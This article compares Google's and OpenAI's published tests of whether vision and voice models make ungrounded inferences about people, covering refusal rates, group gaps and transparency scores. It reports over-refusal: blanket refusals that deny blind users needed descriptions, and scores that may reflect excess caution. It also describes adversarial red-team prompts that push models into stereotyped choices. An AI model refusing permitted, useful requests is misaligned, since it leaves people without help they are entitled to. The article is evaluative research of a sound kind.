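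The cards also don't show whether Google did anything about the skin-tone gap. The 2.0 Flash card predates Google's report of the gap and the 3 Pro card came after it, but both list the same six mitigations in the same words, from "dataset filtering" to "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind refers readers to the 3 Pro card.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Google published a much longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. A chapter on mitigations covers training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, and enforcement against accounts after launch. At least 80 pages then cover what Google calls frontier safety, meaning the risk of severe harm from very capable models. The topics include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

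Gemini 4 Argon also has a model card, which Google DeepMind updated on 13 October 2026. These two documents are the places to check for a newer result on ungrounded inferences.

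## How OpenAI's disclosures compare

OpenAI published a test for ungrounded inferences about ten weeks before Google released Gemini 1.0, and it has since given refusal rates for several models. Google gave no rates for Gemini 1.0 or 2.5, but it did compare groups of people. OpenAI published no such comparison for this test.

### GPT-4V and the decision to refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covered GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. It defined ungrounded inferences as those "not justified by the information the user has provided", whether in the image or in the text. Its examples were answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person. OpenAI wrote that such a picture typically doesn't contain enough information to answer these questions, and that a model that answers them may reinforce biases or give inaccurate information.

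The second question is sometimes answerable, as with the woman testing a circuit at an electrical panel. The first almost never is, and it also pushes the model to pick somebody. OpenAI recruited outside experts, known as red teamers, to look for failures in early versions of GPT-4V. When they forced a similar choice by asking the model to decide between several options and explain its decision, the explanations frequently contained stereotypes and ungrounded inferences.

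Open-ended questions also caused problems. When a tester asked an early version to advise the woman in a picture, it focused on body weight and body positivity. This is only one example, but it illustrates a problem that Google's published image results leave out, since its finding on Gemini 1.0 covered only inferences that a user asked for.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people, using red-teaming examples that human reviewers had checked. For a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?", the target answer was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Google described no training aimed so directly at this problem.

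After the training, GPT-4V refused 100% of the requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI also scored the style of the refusals, counting only short ones as correct, and that score rose from 7.5% to 50%.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI did not describe any control images that contain the evidence for an answer. Such images could have revealed over-refusal. OpenAI called its policy "a conservative approach" and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk contexts.

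GPT-4V also refused most requests to state sensitive traits such as age and race. Here OpenAI did compare groups, using public collections of face photographs to test how accurately the model picked a person's gender, race and age from five options. OpenAI reported similar accuracy across the three traits and plotted the lowest and highest accuracy for any group. The test measured quality-of-service gaps in recognition, so a model could pass it while still guessing at some groups' jobs more often than others'.

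### What refusals cost blind users

Some blind and low-vision people had good reasons to want descriptions of faces. From March 2023, OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for them, on a service that used GPT-4V to describe photographs from a user's phone. The pilot began with nearly 200 testers and grew to 16,000 users by September. Together they requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

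According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around a room or in a mirror. One tester called it "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, some of whom had died.

A refusal is therefore a bigger problem for a blind user than for someone who can look at the picture. But so is a wrong answer, because a blind user can't easily check it. The same testers complained that the model made basic errors with misleading confidence, and one said it had described an item that wasn't on the menu. If it told a blind user that a stranger at the door was a delivery driver, the user couldn't quickly tell whether the answer was based on a uniform or a stereotype.

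OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces and people without naming anyone. It left open whether blind users should get special treatment in general. The Be My Eyes exception means that refusal rates measured on one version of GPT-4V may not hold in a product with different rules.

### Accents and intelligence in GPT-4o

A year later OpenAI replaced the blanket refusal with a finer rule, but for voices. GPT-4o could listen to speech as well as look at images, and in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) the company separated two kinds of conclusion about a speaker:

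- An ungrounded inference is one that the audio alone could not support, such as a conclusion about the speaker's intelligence, religious beliefs, occupation or criminal history. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these requests.
- Sensitive trait attribution covers things that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to answer with a hedge, for example, "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

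Under this rule, "Do I sound Italian?" should get a hedged answer, which fits Google's view that refusing the question is a mistake. The boundary is debatable, because OpenAI put nationality in the category that gets an answer even though an accent is often weak evidence of it.

OpenAI also sometimes categorized the same trait differently depending on the medium. It listed race among the things a voice can't establish, but had treated it as a sensitive trait in photographs. GPT-4V was supposed to refuse most questions about sensitive traits, while GPT-4o was supposed to answer them cautiously when they concerned a voice. Scoring both models only on refusals would therefore penalize GPT-4o for following its instructions.

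OpenAI reported that accuracy on the two categories together rose from 0.60 for an early version of GPT-4o to 0.84 for the released one. A correct response meant refusing the first kind of request, such as questions about intelligence, and safely answering the second, such as questions about accents. The combined figure doesn't show how the errors were split between the two. If the test had equal numbers of each, the released model could have refused every request of the first kind but handled only 68% of the second correctly. It could also have handled all of the second correctly but refused only 68% of the first, which would be much worse for anyone worried about stereotyping.

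OpenAI gave more detail about another test in the same card, on identifying speakers by voice. It reported separate results for requests the model should refuse, where accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and requests the model should answer, where accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.83. The separate results show that over-refusal remained the bigger problem.

The 0.84 figure applies only to audio. For images, OpenAI wrote only that it had evaluated GPT-4o's vision and found no risks beyond those in its earlier cards. It also checked whether the model's safety behavior changed with the speaker's voice, using a set that included 27 English voice samples from people in a wide range of countries, and found no variation overall. That test covered refusals in general, and OpenAI gave no separate result for ungrounded inferences.

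### Scores for o3 and o4-mini

The most detailed published scores on images come from OpenAI (2025), in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI repeated its 2023 definition and example questions, and again used an automatic test of whether the models refused. It compared them with an older reasoning model, o1:

| Prompts | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
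|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

If the scores are shares of requests refused, o4-mini failed to refuse about one ordinary request in twenty and nearly one adversarial request in five. OpenAI did not explain what made a prompt adversarial in this test. A hypothetical example is a user who says two photographs show actors and tells the model to cast one of them as the criminal.

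OpenAI summarized the results as roughly equal to o1's or better. That is fair for o3, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI did not give. With 100 separate adversarial prompts per model, the ten-point difference between o3 and o1 would be about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The one-point difference between o4-mini and o1 would be too small to distinguish from chance. Some of OpenAI's test sets are smaller than that. In the same card, OpenAI disclosed that a category of extremist propaganda had only 30 prompts, so a single answer moved the score by more than three points.

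The scores also do not show that OpenAI's models got worse after GPT-4V's 100%. OpenAI did not say that it used the same prompts in 2023 and 2025, and a harder test would lower a model's score even if the model had not changed.

The 2025 card contains some evidence of over-refusal, but not for questions about people in photographs. On harmless text requests that touch on safety topics, such as translating a question about bombs, o3 scored 0.84, o4-mini 0.81 and o1 0.86, where 1 means the model always complied. On harmless requests to generate an image, with OpenAI's other safeguards also running, o3 scored 0.55 and o4-mini 0.64. OpenAI gives no matching score for harmless questions about photographs, so o3's 0.99 could partly reflect excess caution.

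OpenAI also tested whether the models' text answers showed harmful differences in stereotypes depending on whether the user's name was more common among men or women. The test used more than 600 difficult prompts, and OpenAI estimated the difference in ordinary use at between 0.004 and 0.007 for the three models. It did not report a similar test with photographs, which would change the person in the picture and keep the question fixed.

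The safety evaluations chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does not name the ungrounded inference test. It describes the image tests as checks for unsafe output when the combined text and image break OpenAI's rules. As with Google's "Image to Text Safety" score, a model that guesses at a stranger's job could easily pass this kind of check.

A refusal score would also suit GPT-5 less well. OpenAI used to train models either to comply or to refuse, but had moved towards what it calls safe completions, which are as helpful as its safety policy allows. If a model trained for safe completions described what a picture does show instead of refusing, a test that counts only refusals could mark a good answer as a failure.

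OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6 Astra. A newer score may appear there or in the GPT-5 card's appendices.

### The two companies side by side

The table covers images only, so it leaves out the GPT-4o result.

| | Google, Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 | OpenAI, GPT-4V, o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Conveyed through questions that an image alone usually can't answer | Inferences that the supplied image and text don't justify |
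| Desired behavior | Refuse when the image lacks the evidence | Refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people |
| Test data | Questions such as a person's level of education; number of prompts not published | Questions such as "what job does she have?"; number of prompts not published |
| Measure | For Gemini 1.0, people judged whether the model refused and whether its answer relied on visible evidence | An automatic test of whether the model refused |
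| Numbers | None | 100% for GPT-4V; for o3 and o4-mini, 0.95 to 0.99 on ordinary prompts and 0.81 to 0.92 on adversarial ones |
| Breakdown by group | In words: no consistent pattern for 1.0, more inferences about lighter-skinned people for 2.5 | None for this test |
| Control images that hold the evidence | Included for 1.0, without separate results | None described |
| Mitigation | None tied specifically to this problem | Training to refuse |

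Google's test design for Gemini 1.0 was better in one respect, because its control images could reveal over-refusal. But readers can learn more from OpenAI's weaker test because OpenAI published the scores.

### Why the results can't rank the models

Someone choosing between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 for a photo description service might want to know which makes fewer ungrounded inferences about people. OpenAI's score suggests that o3 rarely answers ordinary questions that call for such inferences. Google's statement that ungrounded inferences fell relative to Gemini 1.5 would be true whether the rate dropped from 40% to 16% or from 4% to 1%, so Gemini could be well behind o3 or level with it.

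A rate from Google would not be enough to compare its models with OpenAI's, because the companies count different things. If a model replied, "I can't tell what she does, but she's dressed for a building site," Google's annotators could find that the reply relies on visible evidence, while OpenAI's automatic test might record a failure to refuse.

The published results can't rank the models on fairness between groups either, although OpenAI's scores do limit how large a gap could be. Let *f* be the share of all requests that a model fails to refuse, and *w* the share of requests that concern one group. The gap is largest if every failure concerns that group. As long as *f* is no larger than *w*, this gives

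$$\text{largest possible gap} = \frac{f}{w}$$

If half of OpenAI's ordinary prompts showed darker-skinned people and half showed lighter-skinned people, o3's overall score of 0.99 would mean that its scores for the two groups differed by at most two percentage points. With the same split, the limit for o4-mini on adversarial prompts would be 38 points. The actual gaps would probably be much smaller, since the failures are unlikely to all involve one group.

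But the limit depends on the mix of pictures, which OpenAI did not publish. If only a tenth of the ordinary prompts showed darker-skinned people, o4-mini could score 0.95 while making guesses about half of the darker-skinned people and none of the lighter-skinned people.

### How Stanford's transparency index scored the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Stanford University researchers, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. It reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of risks but revealed little about their methods. Google's and OpenAI's accounts of ungrounded inferences fit this pattern.

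The scorecards come from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which gives one point or none for each of 100 questions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* assesses Gemini 2.5 Pro and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* assesses o3. These are the scores most relevant to the tests described above:

| Did the company disclose... | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
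| the risks it considered? | 1 | 1 |
| precise results for most of those risks? | 0 | 1 |
| the means for outsiders to repeat the risk tests? | 0 | 0 |
| its post-training mitigations? | 1 | 1 |
| which mitigation addresses which risk? | 0 | 1 |
| results before and after mitigation? | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI earned the point for precise results and Google did not, but the difference doesn't depend on ungrounded inferences, which neither company listed as a risk. Asked about risks, OpenAI listed three severe ones: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google listed ten, made up of six kinds of forbidden content and four severe risks. Stanford CRFM found precise results only for the four severe risks, short of the majority Google needed for the point. Google might have earned it by listing fewer risks.

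The mitigation scores are more relevant. OpenAI told Stanford CRFM that one of o3's three main post-training mitigations was training it to refuse to identify people or draw ungrounded inferences from images. CRFM gave OpenAI the points for describing its mitigations and matching them to risks. It also gave OpenAI the point for before-and-after results, but noted that these did not show the effect of the refusal training, so readers know how often o3 refuses but not how often it would have refused without that training.

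Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scorecard for GPT-4 from an earlier edition, gave the company no point for evaluating unintentional harms such as bias. The assessors objected that OpenAI had given too little detail about its prompts. They were judging the original GPT-4 system card, but the objection applies equally to the image test, for which OpenAI published only a few example questions.

*Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that OpenAI fell from second place for transparency in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025 among the six companies scored every year. It also reports that Google was significantly late in releasing its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. Google disclosed the skin-tone gap in that technical report.

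The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well with a model that guesses constantly. Outsiders could get better evidence of how the models behave by giving the same photographs to both companies' models. Both companies sell access to their models and offer credits to researchers, and OpenAI's were worth up to $1,000 per person. A tester could match the scenes, include control images, and have the same annotators grade every answer without knowing which model wrote it. OpenAI also lets developers use fixed, dated model versions, so other researchers could repeat the test on the same version while it remains available.
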